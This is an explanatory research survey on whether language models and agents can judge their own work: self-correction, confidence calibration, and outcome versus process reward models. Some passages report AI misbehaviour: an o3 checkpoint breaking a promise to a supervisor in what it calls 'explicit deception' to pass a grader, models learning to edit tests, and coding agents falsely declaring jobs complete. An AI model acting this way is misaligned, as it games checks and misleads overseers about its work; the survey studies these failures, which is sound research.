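In some of the Reflexion experiments, the agent learned after each attempt at a HotpotQA question whether its answer matched the correct one. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this information matters. Models answered questions, criticized their answers and answered again, first with the correct answers used to decide when to stop and then without them. The questions included school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from CommonSenseQA.

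| | First answer | Revised, labels decide when to stop | Revised twice, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

With the labels, the models retried only their wrong answers, so even random guessing would raise the score on a multiple-choice test. Without labels, the models had to decide which answers to keep, and they did it badly. Huang and colleagues concluded that models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning". Having several copies of a model debate each other did not solve the problem either. With nine responses per problem, debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

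That conclusion is now too strong, but the underlying difficulty remains. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the effect of revision as

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery − A × harm

where A is the accuracy of the first answers, recovery is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and harm is the share of right answers that it spoils. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. That looks like a good trade, yet accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The model had started at 89%, so it had far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to repair. The break-even point is recovery / (recovery + harm), here about 87%. With the same two rates, a model that started at 60% would gain almost 11 points. A better model therefore needs better judgement about its own answers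 just to avoid losing ground.

Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 pairings of open-weight models with benchmarks. Some of these pairings involved reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of thought before answering. Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 arithmetic answers and made 31 correct ones wrong, although a tight token limit cut off its reasoning in about half of its first attempts.

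Reasoning models also recheck their work without being asked. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) identified each candidate answer that eight such models reached on mathematics problems and compared it with the next. Over 90% of the rechecks left the answer unchanged, whether right or wrong, and mostly under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Everything after the first candidate used 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. Rechecking did not produce a gain in 2023. The analysis leaves out any errors the models caught before reaching a first candidate, so it may understate what self-checking contributes. But the models used their effort poorly, rechecking more on easy problems than on hard ones.

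Sometimes a model misses an error that it is able to recognize. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and measured

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply / accuracy when it is in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%, because its recovery rate is 65% lower. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training, and adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of it. Those errors were planted, but when Tsui took real mistakes that models had left uncorrected and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Attributing the mistake to the user was therefore not enough in most of these cases, and the model may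 be unable to detect that the answer is wrong.

### When the check is complete

Unaided revision works much better where answers are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models SAT problems, in which the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. For example:

(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z)

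Finding values that satisfy the formula can require a long search, but checking them takes one pass through it. Setting x true and the others false makes the second clause false, while setting all three true satisfies every clause. After one revision, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems. On a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, by contrast, Haiku changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong.

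In the word game Codenames, a clue can be better or worse but not simply correct. Haiku replaced its first clue on about 99% of turns and its score fell, although the other four models improved slightly. SAT is only one benchmark, so it can't establish the rule. But Stav and colleagues found a similar pattern within a broad reasoning benchmark, where revision tended to help more on subtasks that two language models had rated as easier to verify.

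The models checked their SAT answers themselves and could make mistakes. A short program can do the same substitution without error, accepting every correct answer and rejecting every incorrect one. Proof checkers such as Lean bring this kind of certainty to mathematics. They are programs that compare each line of a formal proof with fixed rules of logic. If the checker accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms. The agent may have found the proof through insight, a false analogy or a million trial variations, but the checker examines only the finished proof, so nobody has to trust the agent's thinking or even look at it. This is the best case for judging by outcomes, and no method that inspects an agent's reasoning offers a comparable guarantee.

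The guarantee covers only the formal statement, though. Suppose an agent translates a conjecture about whole numbers and by mistake requires n to be both greater than 5 and less than 3. No such number exists, so the agent can prove anything about n, and the checker will correctly accept the proof. Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended question. When the checker accepts a proof, the agent knows it has finished, but a rejection doesn't show whether the theorem is false or whether the approach is worth pursuing.

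### One verdict for forty steps

A verdict on a whole run gives little indication of which steps deserve credit or blame, a difficulty researchers call the credit assignment problem. Suppose a task takes 40 steps, each step has a 98% chance of being right, and any wrong step ruins the result. The chance of success is then 0.98^40, or about 45%. On average, a failed run contains 1.4 wrong steps, so the verdict "failed" also covers more than 38 correct ones.

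Outcome reward models, such as the one Uesato and colleagues trained, learn from verdicts of this kind. They can then rank new attempts when no test is available, or supply the reward for further training. In their training data, every step of a failed attempt gets a failing label, even if the step was sound. Across many varied attempts these errors partly average out, because bad steps appear more often in failures than in successes. An agent partway through a single unfamiliar task has no such collection of attempts to learn from.

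An agent could look for the step that caused a failure by restarting the run from different points. If six of ten restarts from just before step 17 succeed, but only one of ten from just after it does, step 17 probably caused the failure. But this takes 20 extra runs to examine one step, and it requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, so it doesn't work after an action that can't be undone, such as sending an email. Process reward models, covered in a later section, score each step directly.

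Reflexion has a model read the failed run and name the mistake. One of its published examples shows how uncertain such a diagnosis is. The task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent found both on desk 1, picked up the mug, walked to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. In its note on the failure, the model blamed the order of the search and said it should have looked for the lamp first. It also recorded that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, the agent went to desk 1, again picked up the mug first, switched on the lamp and succeeded, so the order had not caused the failure. The note helped because it recorded where the lamp was, but the passing result didn't show that the diagnosis was wrong.

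Success can mislead in the same way when a model learns from it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from earlier research. A game-playing program rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead, and a pneumonia detector learned to recognize which hospital had taken the X-ray. Both produced correct outputs for the wrong reasons, so scores on their training data could not reveal the problem.

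### Passing the visible cases

Few tests cover the whole goal, and an agent that revises until its tests pass may satisfy only the part they cover. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured this by having coding agents build other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In ten "creation" tasks, the builder received a written requirement and two sample cases. It could submit a version, see its score on the samples and revise. The researchers then ran the finished agent on six cases the builder had not seen, and a language model graded the results against a rubric based on the requirement.

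Five builders each attempted all ten tasks, for a total of 50 runs. In 11 of them, the builder finished with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases. The products of those 11 runs averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. The average over all 50 runs was 11.2, so the other 39 must have averaged about 11.6. In this experiment, a builder that used a visible score of 90 or more to decide which projects were finished would have done no better than picking at random.

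Not all of that gap is overfitting (fitting the product to the sample cases at the expense of others). The unseen cases deliberately tested parts of the requirement that the samples left out, although the builder could read about those parts. Five tasks in which builders improved an existing agent allow a cleaner comparison, because the visible and unseen cases came from the same pool. The average gain was 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones. One builder, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, added rules that matched keywords to ready-made instructions for the kinds of task it had seen. Its product gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the unseen ones.

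The visible sample cases were still useful. In repeated builds of two products, providing two sample cases instead of none raised the score on unseen cases by about 34 points for PDF translation and 29 for making slides. Providing four instead of two did not improve the PDF score, and the slides score fell. Telling the agent to write more tests and run the product from start to finish did not clearly improve the average score, though with three builds per condition, only a large effect would have been detectable.

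It was also hard to tell the good products from the bad by reading their code. Excluding the weakest builder's products, a language model that reviewed the code gave a quality score of 44.2 to products that scored zero on the unseen cases and 45.8 to the rest. Running the products revealed far more, since 58% of the runs on unseen cases failed outright, nearly all by crashing or timing out. This supports judging by outcomes, provided that the agent tests enough of them.

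The builders' own final reports also gave some false assurance. Wang and colleagues compared 61 of these reports with the records of the runs and found nine in which the builder claimed work that the records contradicted. In all nine, the builder declared the job complete. The records contradicted none of the reports in which the builder admitted partial failure, so those reports were more trustworthy in this sample.

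### Learning what the grader rewards

An agent can also learn during training to treat the verdict itself as the goal. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model that tries to do what users want will act like one that tries to score well as long as the grader rewards what users want. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

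They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader favored double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership favored single ones. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The documents never described how any model behaved, so there was no behavior to imitate. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a model might disbelieve them or suspect a test. The researchers then compared the code that the two copies wrote:

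gap = rate of double quotes when the grader wants them − rate when leadership wants them

The gap is positive if the grader's wishes count more than leadership's, negative if they count less, and zero if both count equally. The two had to conflict because, in early trials with only one authority, models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing.

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3 model, taken at successive stages of a training run that developed its capabilities without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the opposing authority was leadership, users or a fictional EU law. Gaps that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

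A second experiment tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents said | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
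| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was therefore more honest than the other checkpoint when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but far less honest when it believed the opposite. The gap also widened on a second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report.

This evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the researchers had to adjust their documents extensively before the method worked reliably. The growth was small or uncertain on two of the four main coding evaluations. However, a separate comparison supports the link with training. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had trained two other models on programming tasks in which they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 points before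 that training to 86 after it in one model, and from 2 to 15 in the other.

An agent working alone risks replacing the question "have I finished?" with a prediction of the grader's verdict. In one transcript from the late checkpoint, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the model considers admitting that it cannot complete the task honestly, writes "Would grader mark that as a pass?", predicts that the unit tests would fail, and decides to break its promise. It described its plan as "explicit deception", so it had not misjudged what it was doing, but it acted on its prediction of the grade. Predicting the verdict does little harm if the grader is a proof checker and the formal statement is right. If the grader is an incomplete test suite, the same habit favors faulty work that the tests miss, and an open-ended task may have no grader to predict.

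## How well agents estimate their own chances of success

An agent with no test to run can still estimate its chances of success. Researchers first studied such estimates for single questions. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measured two kinds of estimate. For P(True), they showed a model an answer it had written, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "true". For P(IK), the "probability that I know", they showed the model only the question. They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained the model, through an extra output, to predict the share that were correct.

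On new trivia questions, the P(IK) estimates of their largest model had an AUROC of 0.86. The estimates also rose when the prompt contained relevant information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the estimate rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers added an encyclopedia article about Idaho's, although the training for these estimates had included no such articles. With training on trivia alone, the estimates were less accurate on other kinds of task, with an AUROC of 0.69 for writing Python functions and 0.62 for school arithmetic problems. Estimates outside trivia were also often badly calibrated, usually too low.

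A high P(IK) might mean only that a question is easy for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size and design, trained on different text. Model A's P(IK) averaged 46% on questions that only A answered correctly and 41% on questions that only model B answered correctly. Model B's averaged 48% on the questions that only B answered correctly and 41% on those that only A did. The estimates therefore partly reflected which questions each particular model could answer, but the difference averaged only about six percentage points.

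### From one answer to a whole task

The probability that an agent succeeds at a whole task, P(IS), depends on a long series of edits, commands and decisions. Kaddour and colleagues measured it on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs in which the average fix changes 107 lines across four files. Three models attempted the repairs. For each attempt, other agents running the same model then estimated the chance of success, without special training in estimation.

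Before the work, the estimating agent had the problem description and the existing code. During the work, it had the first quarter, half or three-quarters of the trajectory. Afterwards, it had the finished patch, and was asked either to judge whether the patch was correct (the standard review) or to look for bugs before giving a number (the adversarial review). None of these agents could run the code, so they lacked the evidence that was most revealing in AgentSWE. The table gives the average estimate, followed by the AUROC.

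| Time of the estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% / 0.62 | 99% / 0.53 | 64% / 0.64 |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% / 0.53 | 87% / 0.49 | 58% / 0.62 |
| Halfway | 63% / 0.51 | 80% / 0.64 | 37% / 0.52 |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% / 0.53 | 67% / 0.64 | 17% / 0.52 |
| After, standard review | 73% / 0.58 | 77% / 0.51 | 61% / 0.55 |
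| After, adversarial review | 61% / 0.55 | 62% / 0.57 | 47% / 0.64 |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

The standard reviews were far too optimistic. Always guessing each model's actual success rate would have given Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 for the three models (lower is better). The standard reviewers scored 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36, and even the adversarial reviewers did worse than the constant guess. The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all methods, 62% of the estimates for failing work were at or above 70%, while only 11% of the estimates for successful work were below 30%.

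In a small test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, and Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, by 19 points. The estimates were too high in every pairing, so favoritism toward a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. Consulting other models wouldn't have helped much. If any estimate above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the three models' forecasts before the work agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

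Experience may not correct the problem. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, Barkan and colleagues found that leading models predicted their success better than chance, but their predictions did not improve as they became familiar with the tasks. Reasoning models did no better than others in that study. The survey also reports that Cash and colleagues found that models, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence after seeing how they had performed.

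### Forecasts before the work and reviews after it

For all three models, forecasts made before work on the patch began ranked the tasks by likelihood of success slightly better than standard reviews of the finished patch. This is surprising because the reviewer has the same problem description and codebase, plus the patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws the reviewer's attention away from what makes the task hard.

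One example comes from the web browser qutebrowser, where the task was to add a new dark-mode option from the underlying browser engine. Before the work began, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success, because the fix depended on the exact name of a setting in Chromium (the software the engine is built on) and the agent had no reference to look up the name. Afterwards, the reviewing agent saw tidy code that handled the new option and the relevant software versions, wrote that the "logic seems sound", and estimated 82%. The reviewer no longer gave the original doubt much weight, though nothing in the code had resolved it, and the patch failed.

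The statistical evidence for this pattern is weak. GPT's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75), and its reviews had 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70). Claude's intervals also overlapped, and both of Gemini's figures were close to chance. Even if there were no real difference, forecasts would beat reviews for all three models about one time in eight, and the three results aren't independent because the models attempted the same tasks. The comparison may also favor forecasts, because each model made only one attempt per task. A model can raise its AUROC across different tasks by recognizing which ones are hard, as with the two Django repairs, and a forecast made before the work is mainly a judgment of difficulty. Still, it is striking that access to the finished patch produced no visible improvement.

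Estimates fell steadily during the work, with confidence dropping over the course of the run in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. These drops did little to identify failing runs, because average confidence on successful runs stayed within five points of that on failed runs throughout. Claude's confidence fell further on the runs that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points), so a harness that stopped runs after a steep drop would have stopped good runs slightly more often than bad ones. Gemini was a partial exception, with an AUROC of 0.64 from the halfway point.

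GPT's calibration error fell from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last checkpoints because its average estimate, which started far above the true success rate, moved down towards it. GPT didn't get any better at separating successes from failures. Claude's estimates fell below the true rate, to 17%, but the standard review of the finished patches then gave an average estimate of 61%. During the run, the agent was asked about signs of confusion and was reading unfinished work, whereas the reviewer saw only a complete patch. These differences in wording and material probably explain much of the jump.

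### Lower confidence or better judgement

Adversarial review reduced overconfidence for all three models, as it did in the Open Library repair. Kaddour and colleagues measured how far the adversarial estimates fell below the standard ones, separately for good and bad patches, to see whether the reviewers had found real faults or simply lowered every estimate.

| | Fall on patches that passed | Fall on patches that failed | Difference |
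|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 1 point |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 13 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 8 points |

GPT's estimates fell almost uniformly, and its AUROC didn't improve. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on failing patches, which suggests that looking for bugs turned up real problems, and the AUROC rose for both. But neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude), and Gemini had only 22 successes. Adversarial reviews also cost more, at $0.52 each compared with $0.23 for a standard review.

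For GPT, a simple correction achieved more. Platt scaling converts a score s into a new probability:

new estimate = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

The numbers a and b come from fitting the formula to past estimates whose outcomes are known. The formula reduced the calibration error of GPT's standard reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, while adversarial review reduced it only to 0.30. But rescaling can't make the estimates better at separating good patches from bad. GPT's original estimates barely separated them, so the corrected ones are probably all fairly close to 35%. Someone who knew that the agent succeeds about a third of the time could have given that figure without a review. The correction also needs a record of outcomes on similar tasks, and it may stop working when the tasks change.

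### Asking for confidence at every step

An agent can also report its confidence with each action. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, compared three ways of doing this on five models. In the simplest version, the agent rated its confidence at each step but didn't see its earlier ratings. In another, the ratings and their explanations stayed in its history. Matsnev's own version added a separate number for how vague the user's request was, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing), and required the agent to ask for clarification if the number reached 0.5.

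A single confidence score can't show whether a task is difficult or the request is unclear. An agent told to "put a mug somewhere" should ask where, not search more carefully. Matsnev tested a separate score for the clarity of the request by removing details from half the tasks in two benchmarks. With this score, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 48% of the vague household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 26% in the simplest version of the setup, and 94% of the runs in which it asked involved a vague request. On shopping tasks, it asked about only one vague request in ten, and most of its questions concerned requests that were already complete. The separate score helped some of the other models much more on the shopping tasks.

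GPT-5.1 was overconfident with every version on every benchmark, with calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66. With the simplest version, its confidence at the last step still ranked runs well on the shopping benchmark WebShop (AUROC 0.86) and on ALFWorld (0.85), but not on REAL, a set of tasks on simulated websites (0.42). The WebShop and ALFWorld figures are much higher than those for the reviewers in the SWE-bench Pro experiment, possibly because these agents, unlike the reviewers, were acting in the environment and seeing the results.

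Average task success fell slightly as Matsnev added more self-monitoring, from 28.6% with the simplest version to 27.8% with remembered ratings and 27.0% with the separate number for vagueness. Matsnev calls this "capability dilution" and attributes it to a limited reasoning budget. In some failed runs, the agent wrote at length about whether the request was clear and gave little thought to its next action. This explanation is plausible, but the averages only weakly support it, because with at most 2,500 runs per version, each could easily be off by a point. But GPT-5.1 succeeded more often with remembered ratings on both WebShop (41.8% against 31.9%) and ALFWorld (68.5% against 57.5%). All three versions also asked for confidence, so the experiment can't show whether stating confidence itself lowers success.

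One way to score a whole run is to multiply its step ratings, since one bad step can ruin the result. However, the product shrinks as the run gets longer. An agent that states 90% at every step gets 0.59 after five steps and 0.12 after twenty. In ALFWorld, failed runs are usually longer than successful ones, so the product will be lower for failures even if the ratings contain no information.

Matsnev confirmed this by replacing GPT-5.1's ratings with random numbers. On ALFWorld, the products of random numbers had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94, about the same as the products of real ratings (0.90 to 0.96). A score of one divided by the number of steps did better, at 0.96 to 0.99. On WebShop, real ratings added a little, reaching 0.78 to 0.88 compared with 0.71 to 0.81 for random numbers. The formula in Matsnev's paper also takes a root that should cancel most of the length effect, but the published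 scores fit a plain product. A high AUROC for multiplied confidences therefore doesn't show that the agent can judge its own work. Run length is a legitimate warning sign, but a harness can count steps without asking the agent.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Prompts ask for a judgement that ordinary training may never have rewarded. Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers usually gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer, and changed the reward to

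reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81.

Stating an honest confidence minimizes the penalty. Suppose the answer has a true probability p of being correct. The average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's choice of q affects only the (q − p)² term, so the average penalty is lowest when q equals p. If p is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60%, 0.33 for stating 90% and 0.40 for stating 100%.

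The reward for correctness is essential too. Without it, a model could avoid the penalty by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues tried using the penalty alone, the model's accuracy and calibration error both fell to zero. With both terms, if the stated confidence q equals the probability p that the answer is correct, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model always earns a higher average reward by choosing the answer that is more likely to be correct.

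Weighting the penalty too heavily can make a model less accurate. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyzed a reward in which the penalty counts double. The average reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. On a hard question, the model then gets a higher reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns exactly 0. They trained a small Qwen 2.5 model on HotpotQA questions with some of the source passages removed. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, the doubled penalty cut accuracy from 21.0% to 9.6% on hard questions and from 62.7% to 53.0% on easy ones. With the ordinary penalty, accuracy was 20.3% on hard questions and 63.2% on easy ones. On one mathematics dataset, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy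 to almost zero, though on another it did little harm.

Damani and colleagues' version worked well in their main experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and later repeated the training with two other models. In the table, "ordinary" means a reward for correctness alone.

| Model | Calibration error: ordinary → with penalty | AUROC: ordinary → with penalty |
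|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.38 → 0.09 | 0.51 → 0.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.36 → 0.23 | 0.53 → 0.58 |

Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point in each case. Asking the ordinary Qwen2.5 model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the gain came mainly from the training. The improvement partly carried over to six other sets of questions, where the calibration error was still 0.21 with the penalty, compared with 0.46 without it. The newest of the three models, Qwen3-8B, showed the smallest improvement in calibration on HotpotQA.

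*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such limited gains. Before this training, Qwen3-8B and two other models gave confidences below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens only the outputs a model produces during training, so a model that almost never states 30% has few chances to learn when doing so would bring a higher reward. After the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

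To fix this, they add a round of supervised training beforehand. The model attempts each question 50 times, and every attempt gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that attempt's result. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, the target is 80% for a correct attempt and 30% for a wrong one. They also balance the examples so that low and high targets appear equally often. On mathematics benchmarks, adding this stage reduced the calibration error from 0.14 to 0.09 and raised the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. On general questions, the error fell from 0.31 to 0.18, but the AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, improved similarly.

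The evidence is less clear on how much the original reward alone improves discrimination. In Wang and colleagues' final results, Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.82 on mathematics with the calibration reward and 0.73 with ordinary training. But in their record of the training run, calibration improves while the AUROC stays flat. Other researchers are changing what the model reports. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

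These experiments trained small models on single questions with known answers, not agents on whole tasks. The same reward could in principle train P(IS), using the outcome of each run as the label, but collecting the labels would take far more work. Damani and colleagues generated 640,000 responses, 32 for each of 20,000 questions. If each response were a 15-minute software repair, about the longest in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, generating them would take 160,000 hours of running time. Any gaps in the tests that supplied the labels would also distort the agent's confidence, as they do a probe's scores.

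## Checking the written steps of reasoning

An agent usually writes out its reasoning as it works, so its steps can be checked long before there is a result. This checking is done by process reward models, which are language models that take the task, the earlier steps and the newest step, and return a score for the newest step, usually the probability that it is correct. In mathematics, a step is typically one line of a solution, but for agents it has to be larger. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which deals with agents that analyze data, treats a piece of reasoning, the action that follows and the resulting observation as a single step.

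### Where the labels come from

A process reward model is trained on reasoning steps that have already been labeled. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), workers read solutions to hard mathematics problems and marked each step positive, neutral or negative, stopping at the first negative one. They produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, at a cost few research groups could match.

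Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the workers with sampling. A model picks up a solution at a given step and writes eight different continuations. A program then compares each final answer with the known correct one:

step score = continuations that reach the correct answer / all continuations

If 6 of 8 continuations succeed from just before step 5 but only 2 of 8 succeed from just after it, the estimated chance of success has dropped from 75% to 25%, so step 5 probably contains an error. This is the same test as restarting a failed run from different points, but it is easier here because a model can resume a written solution from any line. Eight samples give only a rough estimate. If the true success rate were 50% at both points, a drop at least this large would still occur by chance about 4% of the time, and a 20-step solution has many steps where such a false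 alarm could occur.

The same comparison works with a trained scorer instead of the samples. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) counts a step as correct if the change in score since the end of the previous step is above a chosen threshold. It applies this test even to reward models trained only on outcome labels.

Wang and colleagues considered two ways to turn the samples into a label. The soft label is the fraction of continuations that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if any succeeds and 0 if none does. In the example, the hard label is 1 both before and after step 5, so it doesn't record the error. They still trained on hard labels because these were easier to fit into ordinary language-model training. Their scorer therefore learned to flag steps from which all eight of the sampling model's continuations had failed.

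Labels made by sampling are a form of outcome label. A step's quality is defined as its "potential to deduce the correct answer" and is judged only from a set of final answers, without anyone reading the step. A faulty step gets a good label if the sampling model tends to correct the error afterwards, and a sound step towards a difficult argument gets a bad one if the model can't finish the argument. The method also needs an answer key. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) makes a similar criticism and proposes using a symbolic prover, a program that applies formal rules of logic, to construct faulty chains of reasoning with a known first error. Those labels don't depend on whether anyone reached the right answer. Human labels aren't fully independent of outcomes. Lightman and colleagues' workers had help, as did the annotators in the earlier arithmetic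 study, and theirs was the correct final answers but not worked solutions.

### From step scores to a score for the whole solution

To choose between complete solutions, the step scores have to become one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if errors are independent. With 20 steps that are each 98% reliable, it is 0.98^20, or about 67%. Wang and colleagues took the lowest step score, and *Rewarding the Scientific Process* describes the sum and the mean as the usual choices. The choice can reverse a ranking:

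| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps at 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 19 steps at 0.98, one at 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| 5 steps at 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

One probable error among twenty steps barely lowers the mean. The five-step solution has a higher product than the clean 20-step one, even though each of its steps is less reliable, because it has fewer steps that could be wrong. This ranking is right if errors are independent, but they often aren't, since one misreading of the question can spoil ten steps at once. If errors cluster in this way, the chance that all 20 steps are correct is higher than 67%.

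Lightman and colleagues found little difference between scoring a solution by the product of its step scores and scoring it by the minimum. When they used their reward model to pick one of 1,860 solutions to each problem, the chosen solution had the correct answer on 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

### Two early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues compared judging by steps with judging by answers, using a model with 70 billion parameters. They trained one version to imitate worked solutions to school arithmetic problems and another only on whether its final answers were correct. The two versions got surprisingly similar shares of final answers wrong (22.3% and 23.5%). But the share of correct answers with at least one mistake in the reasoning, which they called trace error, was 11.4% for the version trained on worked solutions and 19.8% for the version trained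 on answers.

In one example of a trace error, the second version had to work out how many face masks someone uses in two days at six a day. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and correctly answered 12. The trace-error figures are imprecise because human raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The rate was 5% for the imitator and 8% for the other version if both raters had to object, but 18% and 32% if one objection was enough.

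The researchers then had reward models choose among 96 solutions from the imitator. The outcome reward model reduced wrong answers to 14.8% and trace error to 4.4%. The process reward model did only slightly better, at 14.1% and 3.5%. The outcome reward model had apparently learned to check steps without any step labels. Its predictions for each step matched the human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a model to recognize a correct step than to work out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

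The scores were also useful for deciding when not to answer. When the system withheld the 30% of answers with the lowest process scores, the error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. The withheld answers therefore included about 12 of every 14 wrong ones.

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger base model (GPT-4), harder problems and far more step labels, and this time the process reward model clearly did better than the outcome reward model. Its advantage grew with the number of candidate solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidate solutions each, it picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

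That comparison wasn't quite fair, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The outcome reward model had roughly ten times as many, while the workers had mostly labelled solutions that looked convincing but were wrong. So the researchers trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using their large process reward model to supply the labels. The models trained on step labels still did better at every dataset size. In the same experiment, training on a few step labels worked about as well as training on many outcome labels, which may explain the near tie in the earlier work.

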